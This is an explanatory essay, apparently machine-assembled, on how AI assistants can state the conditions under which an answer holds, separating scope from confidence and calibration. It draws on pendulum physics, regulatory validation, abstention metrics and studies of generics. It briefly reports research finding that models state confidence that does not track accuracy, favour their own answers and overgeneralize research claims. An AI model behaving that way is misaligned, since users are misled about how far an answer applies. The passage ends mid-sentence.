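# How AI assistants should signal the limits within which their answers hold

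## What the domain of validity of an answer is

The domain of validity of an answer, also called its scope, is the set of conditions under which the answer is correct, including the people, dates, places, definitions and assumptions it applies to. For example, if a user asks how long a pendulum takes to swing out and back, an AI assistant might give the textbook formula T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula is off by about 0.2% if the pendulum swings 10 degrees to either side, and by about 7% if it swings 60 degrees. Whether the answer is right therefore depends on the angle, which the formula doesn't include.

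Whether the assistant should have mentioned the angle depends on who is asking and what they want the number for. The question matters to the developers who decide what to train and test these systems to do.

### Where the pendulum formula fails

The exact equation of motion contains sin θ, where θ is the pendulum's angle from the vertical, and it has no solution in the functions that a first-year student knows. Teachers therefore replace sin θ with θ, which is nearly the same number when θ is small and in radians. The simplified equation is easy to solve and gives the same period however wide the swing. *How nonlinearity affects a pendulum* (Cook, 2026) works through a swing in which θ reaches 60 degrees, where θ is 1.047 radians and sin θ is 0.866. The true period is 7.32% longer than the simplified equation gives. For a pendulum one metre long, it is 2.15 seconds instead of 2.01.

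Cook remarks that there is no simple answer to how small the angle has to be, although instructors often give one, such as "less than 10 degrees". Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, report that the error passes 0.1% at a swing of 7 degrees and 0.5% at 16 degrees, and reaches 15.3% at 90 degrees. They use 0.1% as a threshold because it is the typical error of a stopwatch measurement.

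A stopwatch can't detect small errors, though. *The AGM Simple Pendulum* (2012) gives the case of a grandfather clock whose pendulum swings only 5 degrees, well inside Lima and Arun's limit. If the owner used the formula to set the pendulum's length, the clock would lose between four and eight minutes a week. That error is less than a tenth of a percent, which is small enough for the student with the stopwatch but too large for the clock's owner. So the domain of validity has no definite limit until someone decides how much error is tolerable.

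Besides a small angle, the formula assumes a weightless cord, no friction, and a value of g that fits the location. Using g for the wrong latitude can cause about as large an error as ignoring the effect of a 10-degree swing.

### The domain of validity and the implied domain

The implied domain, I, is the set of conditions to which a reader takes the answer to apply. The answer misleads the reader in the cases that lie in I but outside the domain of validity, D (in set notation, I \ D). Take a student who needs an accuracy of 0.1% and assumes that the pendulum formula works for any swing. For this student, D ends at 7 degrees but I includes every swing, so the answer misleads the student about any pendulum with a wider swing. A physicist who reads the same answer and mentally adds "for small angles" has an I that fits inside D, and is not misled.

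Cases can also fall inside D but outside I. A reader who wrongly believes that the formula works only for clocks will not use it on a plumb line. That reader misses a valid use of the formula but does not get a wrong number.

An assistant can shrink I \ D by adding a scope signal, which makes I smaller, or by giving a better answer, which makes D larger. A scope signal is any wording that tells the reader where the answer holds or stops holding, such as "for swings of a few degrees". As an example of a better answer, Lima and Arun discuss a correction that Bernoulli found in 1749, which multiplies the simple formula by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the widest angle of the swing. The corrected formula stays within 0.1% up to 41 degrees, but it is longer and the reader has to measure one more number. It still needs a scope signal at 60 degrees, where its error reaches 0.5%.

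Once the tolerance is fixed, D depends on the subject matter, and a knowledgeable assistant can often work it out. But I depends on what the reader has in mind, so the assistant has to guess it from the question and the rest of the conversation.

People normally leave conditions out in conversation. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "she didn't make it", which could mean that a woman failed to finish a race or that she did not produce a certain vase. Listeners usually supply the missing piece from context automatically. They can't do so when they don't know that a piece is missing, as with the student and the pendulum. Studies suggest that readers often fill such gaps too broadly.

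### Three sources of limits

Some limits come from unstated assumptions. "Water boils at 100 °C" is correct at sea-level air pressure, but in Denver, about 1,600 metres up, water boils at about 95 °C. The small-angle condition is another such assumption. These limits tend to be the easiest to locate, because we can calculate from the physics where the answer fails and by how much.

Other limits come from the range of the data. Someone who timed the morning bus into town throughout August may report that the ride takes twenty minutes. That is true in August but may not be once schools open in September. Here the data covered a single period; in other cases they cover a single place or group of people. These limits are harder to find than the one for boiling water, because the answer might still hold outside the range of the data and nobody has checked. D may well be larger than the evidence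 can establish. A speaker can honestly claim only the part of D that the evidence supports, and overgeneralization means applying or stating a claim more broadly than that.

An answer's validity can also depend on framing, the choice of a definition or standard. Botanically, a peanut is a legume, not a nut. But if a host asks whether a bag of peanuts contains nuts because a guest has an allergy, answering "no" could endanger the guest. More measurement will not resolve this kind of ambiguity, so the assistant has to say which definition it is using or find out which one the reader needs.

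An answer can have all three sorts of limits at once. For example, a figure for average rent in a city may assume that utilities are excluded, come from last year's listings, and use one definition of the city's boundaries.

### Fields that already ask for a stated domain

Chemical regulation has the most formal version of this idea. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has rules for models, called (Q)SARs, that predict a chemical's properties, such as toxicity, from its molecular structure. Its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five pieces of information that should accompany a model when regulators consider it. The third is "a defined domain of applicability". According to an explanatory note, this is needed because the models are simplifications, which inevitably limits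 the chemical structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action for which they can predict reliably.

The first item on the list, "a defined endpoint", requires a developer to identify which experiment the model stands in for, because two laboratories can measure nominally the same property by different protocols and under different conditions. The note's example is the no-observed-effect level, roughly the highest dose at which a test shows no effect. This level is well defined in the sense that a regulation may require it, but it does not identify a specific effect in a specific organ under specified conditions.

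Nearly two decades later, OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) added a check on each individual prediction, because experience had shown that a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions. The assessor asks whether the substance lies within the model's domain. If it clearly lies outside, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction, though exceptions are possible, for example when no laboratory can test the substance but the regulator still needs a number. If the substance falls near the boundary, or its relation to the boundary is unclear, the prediction may be less certain, and the assessor has to look at other evidence of reliability before accepting it.

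Two details of the framework apply to assistants. It defines the domain as the space in which a model "makes predictions with a given reliability", so the tolerance that mattered for the clock is part of the definition. According to the framework, a narrower domain also generally allows better performance, so a developer can achieve higher accuracy by claiming a narrower domain. More important is the shift from assessing the model to assessing a single prediction. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes describes the whole system, but a user with one question needs to know whether this answer covers their case.

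Psychology has no regulator to run such a check, so the proposal there relies on authors. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) asked that the discussion section of every primary research article state which populations its findings should apply to and justify the choice. Few papers did so, they wrote, "leaving readers to assume the broadest possible generalizations". In the terms above, I is as large as it can be when an author states no limits.

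A statement of this kind covers a study's materials, procedures and historical moment as well as its participants. The three psychologists wrote sample statements for their own work. In one of their studies, bridge players expected to do better in each session than they did, even though they remembered their average scores accurately. In the sample statement, the psychologists warn that the pattern might hold only for games that mix skill with luck. They did not want endless lists of limits. A study of hearing need not mention that participants must be able to hear, and a stock closing sentence can record that the researchers know of no other condition on which the result depends. This sentence is sensible because it separates limits that somebody has considered from limits that nobody has thought of.

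The Society for Personality and Social Psychology has since taken up the idea. The first recommendation in its *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* is to clearly describe the population to which the findings or theory should apply.

Both schemes are meant for expert authors with room for an extra paragraph or a form. An assistant usually has room for only a few sentences, and its reader may not know the subject.

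### How assistants learn to answer, and how researchers score them

An assistant begins as a language model, a network that a developer trains on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI (2026) lists the sources for GPT-5.5 as public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, and later on human preferences. Usually, people compare answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Further training shifts the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

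If the people comparing answers in this last stage prefer a simple sentence to one that states its limits, the training pushes the assistant to leave the limits out. Something similar happens with confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues which found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

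Confidence here means the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Calibration is the agreement between that estimate and the facts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Abstention means declining to answer, including by saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research on abstention from the perspectives of the query, the model, and human values.

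For a system that sometimes abstains, coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) write coverage as (C + E)/N and selective risk as E/(C + E), where C is the number of correct answers, E the number of wrong answers and N the number of questions.

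Suppose an assistant drafts answers to 100 questions, with 90% confidence in 60 of them and 50% in the other 40. If 54 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 are correct, the assistant is perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong 26 times. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%, it answers 60 questions, so its coverage is 60%. Six of those answers are wrong, so its selective risk is 10%, down from 26% when it answered everything. However, it also withholds 20 correct answers.

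Coverage (the share of questions a system answers) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers) can each be misleading alone. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Counted over all questions, the first makes far fewer errors (0.05% against 8%), and the second gives far more correct answers (72% against 4.95%). These totals don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most sure about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare selective risk at equal coverage.

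Sometimes both numbers improve together. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, and to withhold the doubtful ones. On a set of trivia questions, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% compared with a simpler confidence filter, and selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of factual questions the component still beat the filter, but under a score that penalises errors it did worse than a system that never answers. So the component had a domain of validity of its own, and the second set lay outside it. (A score that treats errors and abstentions alike would have made guessing look better than silence.)

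Preference training can damage calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a preference-trained model seemed badly miscalibrated, but that flattening all its probabilities by the same rule largely fixed the problem. The paper called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might do harm that the adjustment could not undo. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models before and after the later training stages on about 22,000 factual questions, counting wrong answers to which a model had assigned a probability of at least 95%. Each model gave between 38 and 104 such answers before those stages and between 560 and 2,061 afterwards, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

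Those models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and few calibration figures are public for the large commercial assistants. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

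## Why stating confidence does not state scope

Confidence is how likely an answer is to be right, and scope is the set of conditions under which it holds. An assistant can be sure of an answer that holds in only a few cases, or unsure of one that would hold everywhere if it were true. Confidence and scope are easy to confuse because a cautious tone can suggest either low confidence or narrow scope. A developer who trains an assistant to say "probably" more often may wrongly think that this also tells users the limits of its answers.

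Here are the four combinations, with claims about sleep as examples:

| | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | The 40 students in this trial recalled fewer words after a sleepless night. | All healthy people need sleep. |
| Low confidence | A sleepless night may also have slowed these students' mental arithmetic. | Sleep loss probably harms every kind of memory, at every age. |

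How confident a claim should be and how broadly it should apply both depend on the evidence, but adjusting one does not correct an error in the other. If a trial tested only students, "sleep loss harms memory at every age" is too broad, and adding "probably" does not narrow it.

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compares two sentences about sleep deprivation. The modest one reads "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory." The inflated one opens with "Without question" and extends the claim to "every domain of cognitive function". In the modest sentence, "Some studies suggest" and "may" lower the confidence, while "declarative" limits the scope to memory for facts and events. Removing the hedges would not change that scope.

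Computer-checked proofs are an extreme case of high confidence with narrow scope. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra work on open conjectures in geometric analysis and translated its proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's main library lacks some of the geometry needed, so for the harder proofs the team added the missing facts as named hypotheses. A theorem proved this way is certain only if those hypotheses hold.

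Two of the model's other solutions had a less visible limit. The team's versions of the questions lacked conditions that the original problems needed, and the model's answers depended on those omissions. In one answer, setting a parameter to zero made an equation impose no real restriction. Both answers were correct for the questions as written but did not solve the problems that the original mathematicians had posed. A confidence figure for either proof could not have revealed this, because the proofs were correct.

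### What "probably" leaves open

Suppose a driver asks whether it's fine to leave a car overnight on a certain street, and the assistant answers "Probably." The assistant may only half remember the rule, or it may know that the rule exempts residents, who make up most of the people who ask. In the first case the driver should look up the rule, but in the second they only need to consider whether they are a resident. If the assistant knows the rule, it can say without hedging that only residents may park there overnight.

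A number expresses confidence more precisely than a word, but it doesn't state scope either. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models as a group track a human benchmark well when interpreting words like "unlikely", although a few models' mappings between words and numbers were no better than chance. Even if everybody agreed that "unlikely" meant 30%, they could still disagree about what the 30% refers to.

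*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) points out that the forecast in its title gives a probability without specifying the class of events it refers to. The Europeans surveyed preferred to read it as rain for 30% of the time, and their next choice was rain in 30% of the area. Forecasters mean roughly that rain follows on three out of ten days with conditions like today's. The paper recommends that experts state this "reference class".

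Medical writers have adopted similar advice. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, advises against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" and recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes". The percentage is the same, but the second version adds two scope signals, a period and a population.

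### One number for two regions

Suppose gardeners ask an assistant whether tomatoes planted outdoors this week will escape frost, and the assistant tells all of them yes. Of the askers, 80% live in the south, where the answer is right for 98% of them. The other 20% live in the north, where it is right for 58%. The share of correct answers is

0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.58 = 0.784 + 0.116 = 0.90.

If the assistant adds "I'm 90% sure", its confidence is perfectly calibrated across all the gardeners who ask, but the 10% risk of frost it implies is wrong for both regions. The risk is 2% in the south and 42% in the north. Out of 1,000 askers, 100 lose their plants: 16 of the 800 southerners and 84 of the 200 northerners. A cautious southerner may wait for no good reason, while a northerner who plants takes about four times the stated risk.

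Abstaining when confidence is low doesn't help, because the assistant has the same confidence in every answer. Any threshold lets all of the answers through or none of them. If the assistant could sort the askers by region and answer only the southerners, its coverage would be 80% and its selective risk 2%. It could do better still by answering everyone: "Yes in the south. In the north, about four gardens in ten will still get a frost." (It could also retreat to a coarser answer, such as "by midsummer", that is right in both regions.)

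### Calibration within groups

"90% sure" fails a stricter standard here, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) calls multicalibration. The paper's concern was fairness. A lender could assign every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated for the group as a whole, but members who were very likely to repay would still lose out.

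A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if, for every predicted probability v, the average true probability among members of S who received that prediction is within α of v, with a small allowance for rare predictions. It is α-multicalibrated for a collection of groups, which may overlap, if it is α-calibrated on each of them. For the gardeners, the gap between the predicted and average true probability is 0 over all askers, 0.08 in the south and 0.32 in the north. With α = 0.05, "90% sure" is within the limit overall but not in either region.

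An algorithm can repair such a predictor by finding a group and a predicted value where the predictions disagree with the outcomes, correcting the predictions there, and repeating until no gap is too large. In the example, it would lower the northern figure to 58% and raise the southern one to 98%. These corrections would also reduce the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.064. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy by this measure.

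However, the algorithm must be able to tell from its data who belongs to which group. The paper illustrates this with a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the sunny days there were given a higher chance of rain than the sunny days in B. The complaint is unreasonable because nobody could have identified those days beforehand.

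An assistant is in the forecaster's position when a gardener doesn't mention a region. If nothing else in the conversation indicates the region, 90% is the best single number available, and no further calibration will improve it. But here the gardener knows the region, so the assistant can find out by asking or by using a location setting. Because the assistant knows how frost depends on region, it can instead state the condition and let the gardener apply it.

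Hidden groups of this kind turn up in real data too. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a predictor of whether answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were correct. They had already calibrated it separately for each topic. Among computer-security answers that it rated 70–80% likely to be correct, its average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so it looked well calibrated. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though the predictor gave both groups about 76%.

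Grouping by the model's reasoning as well as by topic lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with grouping by topic alone. This gives developers better probabilities, but users still have no condition to check, since knowing that "the model considered several answers" doesn't help them decide whether an answer applies to their own case.

Calibration within groups also doesn't show which answers in a group are right. Grimbly (2026) notes in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that a model that is right 30% of the time and always states 30% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of that ability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Across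 seven open models, Grimbly found an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in 16 African languages on the same translated questions. To keep its error rate at the English level, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibrating each language separately made the stated probabilities more accurate, but it didn't raise that share because it didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence.

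Some of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than language. When Grimbly compared the African-language answers with answers to only the hardest English questions, chosen to match accuracy, the gap almost disappeared. Either way, a user who learned from English answers how far to trust a model's confidence would be misled in Yoruba or Swahili.

### When a narrow conclusion counts as a weak one

A system can also make the opposite mistake and treat a limited claim as a doubtful one. In the pilot study *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) built a test that distinguishes between the two. They drew 96 conclusions, or "takeaways", from 16 packages of related papers on AI topics such as web agents and scientific claim checking. People then rated how well each package supported its takeaways, labelling 61 takeaways moderate and 35 weak.

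Under the annotation rule, a narrow scope alone does not make a conclusion weak. A conclusion is moderate if it claims no more than the papers measured and the evidence directly supports it. It is weak only if the support is partial, indirect or contested even within that scope. So "method A beat method B on this benchmark" can be moderate even if nobody has tried either method in a real product, but "method A is better" would need more evidence.

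The researchers also built a system, itself called CalBrief, that sorts the papers by role, looks for gaps in the evidence and then assigns a strength label by fixed rules. They added "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" to the original two labels. The system matched the human label on 3 of the 96 takeaways, while calling everything moderate would have matched 61. It downgraded 59 of those 61, often because the package contained no outside validation or evidence from deployment. It thus treated a limit on the conclusion as a doubt about it, although, as Fu and colleagues write, "a claim can be bounded without being unsupported".

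To find the cause, the researchers gave the same takeaways to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash without the rest of the CalBrief system. They scored the labels by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, counts both labels equally and penalises missed and mistaken uses of each. The models averaged 0.530 when they could choose only "moderate" or "weak", and 0.223 when the other two labels were added. Giving them information about gaps and scope as well made almost no difference (0.219). The full CalBrief system scored 0.041. On these figures, the extra labels account for about 63% of the total drop and the system's own rules for about 36%.

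Much of the 63% comes from the scoring. The human labels were all "moderate" or "weak", so a model that chose "uncertain" was always marked wrong, even if the choice was sensible. Counting "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" as "weak" raised Claude Sonnet's best result from 0.270 to 0.647, above its two-label score of 0.555. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash recovered most of their losses but stayed below their two-label scores (0.608 against 0.622, and 0.513 against 0.550). So the models' extra caution carried some information that strict matching hid. A developer who scored an assistant by strict matching might wrongly conclude that giving it more ways to express doubt had made its judgement worse.

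These figures are rough. A second annotator checked only 12 of the strength labels and two judgements about where a conclusion's scope ends. The annotators agreed on all 12 labels, but they would do so about 7% of the time even if their true rate of agreement were 80%. The packages cover a single field, and the gain from merging labels appeared in one of three models. The study's annotation rule, which doesn't depend on sample size, is more useful than the exact 63%.

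### How well confidence and wording track accuracy

Confidence would be of limited use for stating scope even if models reported it perfectly, and they don't. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave a probability for each answer. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Models can therefore be well calibrated, but users can't assume that any given model is.

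Confidence estimates can be much further off on harder tasks. Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose conjectures that it had at least an even chance of resolving. On the 87 that remained after an audit, it gave itself a 62% chance on average and resolved nine, or 10%. Part of that gap may come from the selection, since a list of problems that look easy will include some that aren't. The estimates still had some value for ranking the conjectures (AUROC 0.71), and the 17 rated at 75% or higher included four of the nine successes.

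The same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy in different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several flagship models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Anthropic's Fable 5 reported 89% and was right 97% of the time. Sánchez works for the company Toryx, and the quiz had only 34 underlying questions, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from an even narrower task, guessing an author's age. For five of six frontier models, stated confidence either carried no information about correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong.

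Users seldom see a probability, only wording, and most wrong answers sound sure. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Wrong answers were not reliably more likely to contain a hedge when the question was underspecified.

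*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that hedges tracked accuracy, at least in a system that asks the model to mark what it is answering from memory. With a Qwen model, claims worded as "I am confident" or "certainly" were right 79.9% of the time, "I believe" or "likely" 41.7%, and "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%. But 67% of that model's answers had no such wording, and those were right 58.7% of the time, so a reader who took a plain statement for a confident one would have trusted it too much.

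The meaning of a hedge can also shift from one task to another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by generating further answers and counting how many contradicted it, and they averaged these estimates for each hedge. For GPT-5, a hedge's average on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence with an error of 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on other sets. So even a user who has learned what a model's "probably" means in history questions can't rely on that in medicine.

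Some hedges seem to be mostly style. Bakhshi compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by human experts and non-experts, and counted what he calls performed hesitancy, meaning gestures at complexity or doubt that don't identify any evidence or reason for it. The models used these about twice as often per sentence as either human group. They also ended 24% of their essays on an open question, against 2.7% for the experts. Yet their essays contained nearly twice as many rhetorical triplets as the experts' did, so the models can sound both more forceful and more hesitant than the experts without the evidence calling for either. Bakhshi used a language model to label the texts and did not formally check its labels against human annotators. The prompts had also asked the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have affected the counts.

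Models are overconfident partly because they favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested this by showing a model the same question and answer, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message, and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. Six open models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 did the same, by 8 to 22 points. Models that were simply flattering the user would have rated the user's answers higher. The result suggests that developers can reduce overconfidence without retraining by presenting a draft answer as the user's text before asking the model to rate it, though the rating still covers only whether the answer is right, not whom it applies to.

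### When the limit itself is in doubt

Confidence and scope are hardest to tell apart when nobody is sure where the limit lies. Suppose the frost records cover gardens across the mainland but none on an island off the southern coast, and an islander asks about tomatoes. The assistant might think it 70% likely that the southern figure holds there, because the sea keeps the island mild. The 70% is the assistant's confidence in a claim about scope.

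In theory, scope seems to reduce to confidence. If an assistant had the correct probability for every garden, its answer's domain of validity would be the gardens where that probability was high enough. Fedorova and colleagues note that multicalibration with a separate group for every case would yield the best possible predictor. But an assistant has only a sentence or two, too little to list every garden, and a single probability has to average over many gardens, including ones that the askers could easily have told apart.

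If the asker could settle the doubt, the assistant should name the condition its answer depends on. Suppose a gardener asks whether their plants will escape frost, and their other remarks leave the assistant evenly split on whether they live in the north or the south. If the chance of escaping frost is 98% in one region and 58% in the other, the assistant's overall confidence is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 78%. That figure may be perfectly calibrated, but it is of little use to the gardener, who knows which region they live in.

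When only new data could settle a doubt, a hedge is appropriate, but it should apply only to what the existing data doesn't cover. An assistant with records from the mainland but none from an island could say: "These figures are for the mainland. The island is probably similar to the south, but I have no records from there." A reader in the south can then rely fully on the southern figure, and a reader on the island knows which part is a guess. A general "probably" would give both readers the same warning.

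The assistant's 70% could be as badly calibrated as any other figure it gives. Tests such as ConfidenceBench would not reveal this, because they cover a model's estimates of how likely its answers are to be correct, not of how far those answers extend.

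## What readers infer from an answer with no stated limits

Suppose a parent asks whether a walk after dinner lowers blood sugar, and the assistant answers, "Walking after meals lowers blood sugar," but the evidence comes from trials in middle-aged adults with type 2 diabetes. The parent might infer that the claim also holds for their teenage son, who has type 1. They might also infer that because the assistant knew about walking, it will know how much insulin he should take.

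Adding "in adults with type 2 diabetes" would discourage readers from inferring that the claim applies more widely, but probably not from inferring that the assistant will answer other questions correctly. Researchers study the first inference by asking people how widely the claim applies, which comes close to measuring the implied domain directly. They study the second by asking how likely the assistant is to get a different question right. Many other experiments, including most tests of disclaimers, ask only whether people trust or follow the answer in front of them. Those experiments measure confidence and apply to scope only by analogy.

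### From a claim to cases it does not cover

The answer about walking is a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category. A generic can be true whether it holds for a few members of the category or for nearly all of them. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks lay none. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet", which leaves the reader to decide whether it means some people, many people or everyone.

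Readers tend to assume that a generic, which doesn't specify how many cases it covers, covers a high number. In the earlier work that Peters and colleagues review, Cimpian and colleagues (2010) found that undergraduates took generics to refer to almost all members of a category. DeJesus and colleagues (2019) found that psychologists often used generics for results from small, unrepresentative samples, and that undergraduates rated generics as more generalizable and more important than past-tense claims. Introducing a generic with "demonstrates that" often left the claim seeming at least as strong as the bare generic, while "suggests that" tended to weaken it. In contrast to DeJesus and colleagues' finding on tense, Clelland and Haigh (2025) found that laypeople read generics no more broadly than past-tense claims, though they did read them more broadly than quantified claims.

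Peters and colleagues extended this work to scientists and language models. They took 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent psychology and medical journals and worded each in three ways: as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). The 432 participants were 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 experts with higher degrees. Each participant read all 18 conclusions, six in each wording, and rated how credible each one was and how broadly it applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and collected 50 responses from each.

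Across all groups, the past tense lowered perceived generalizability by 0.36 points compared with the generic, and hedging lowered it by 0.30. The past tense slightly raised credibility, by 0.05 points, while hedging lowered it by 0.14. This should reassure writers who fear that a narrower claim will sound weak, because the past tense made claims seem narrower without making them less credible.

The result for hedges is odder, because people read hedged claims more narrowly even though "might" doesn't specify whom a claim covers and "the study suggests" only hints at it. They seem to treat a doubt partly as a limit. (The CalBrief system made the opposite mistake and treated limits as doubts.) So an assistant that says "might" accidentally leads readers to narrow the claim somewhat, but they still don't learn where the limit is, and they believe the claim less.

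The groups' ratings also differed. The table shows how far each group's ratings were from laypeople's, in points on the five-point scale, after adjusting for wording.

| Group | Generalizability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.49 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists from other fields and experts outside science did not differ significantly from laypeople in how broadly they read the conclusions. Peters and colleagues suggest that how broadly people read conclusions may depend on knowing the field rather than on having an advanced degree. But the two expert groups had only 20 and 19 members, and the researchers had calculated that they needed 33 in each. The laypeople also weren't a cross-section of the public, since 179 of the 192 had a bachelor's degree.

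Peters and colleagues consider two explanations for the experts' narrower readings, and the data favour the one that experts are more alert to overreach. If so, wording should affect experts more than it affects laypeople. The other explanation is that experts silently add the usual qualifications, as a physicist reading the pendulum formula adds "for small angles", in which case spelling out a qualification should make little difference to them. When a conclusion changed from a generic to the past tense, psychologists' generalizability ratings fell 0.49 points further than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' fell 0.24 points further.

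The past tense has limited value as a scope signal because it works best on the readers who need it least. Laypeople read even past-tense claims as applying broadly. "Walking after meals lowered blood sugar" may prompt an endocrinologist to ask who was in the trial, but a layperson could easily miss the hint. Relative to laypeople's ratings, the two models' ratings moved in the opposite direction when the tense changed, by 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 for DeepSeek.

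The models' high ratings can matter even if they don't reflect beliefs. Peters and colleagues suggest that the ratings may help explain why models use generics so often when they summarize research.

At the end of the survey, participants chose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Of the people who made a choice, 64% picked "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% picked the past tense and 6% picked the bare generic, which leaves out "This study suggests that". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its responses and "suggests" in the other 48%. DeepSeek was closer to the human participants, with 56% for "suggests" and 40% for the past tense. Several people called the generic overconfident, while ChatGPT-5 often defended it as direct and easy for non-experts to use. People were also dismissive of "might", and one wrote that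 a writer "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

People prefer "suggests", yet they rate hedged claims as less credible. This may be partly because the ratings grouped "suggests" with the unpopular "might". People may also want writers to be careful but believe careful writers a little less.

This evidence may not measure the implied domain directly. A participant who rates a generic as applying to "all people" may believe that the finding holds for everyone, or may only be reporting what the sentence means. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the two. They argue that people weren't just reacting to how broad a sentence sounds, because generics scored higher than past-tense claims on generalizability but lower on credibility. That argument seems weak, because readers who noticed that a generic was broader, and doubted it more for that reason, would produce the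 same pattern. A better test would be to describe a particular person whom the study didn't cover and ask participants whether the finding applies to that person.

### From one good answer to the next question

The parent's other inference, from walking to insulin, is about what the assistant can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such inferences the human generalization function and write it as

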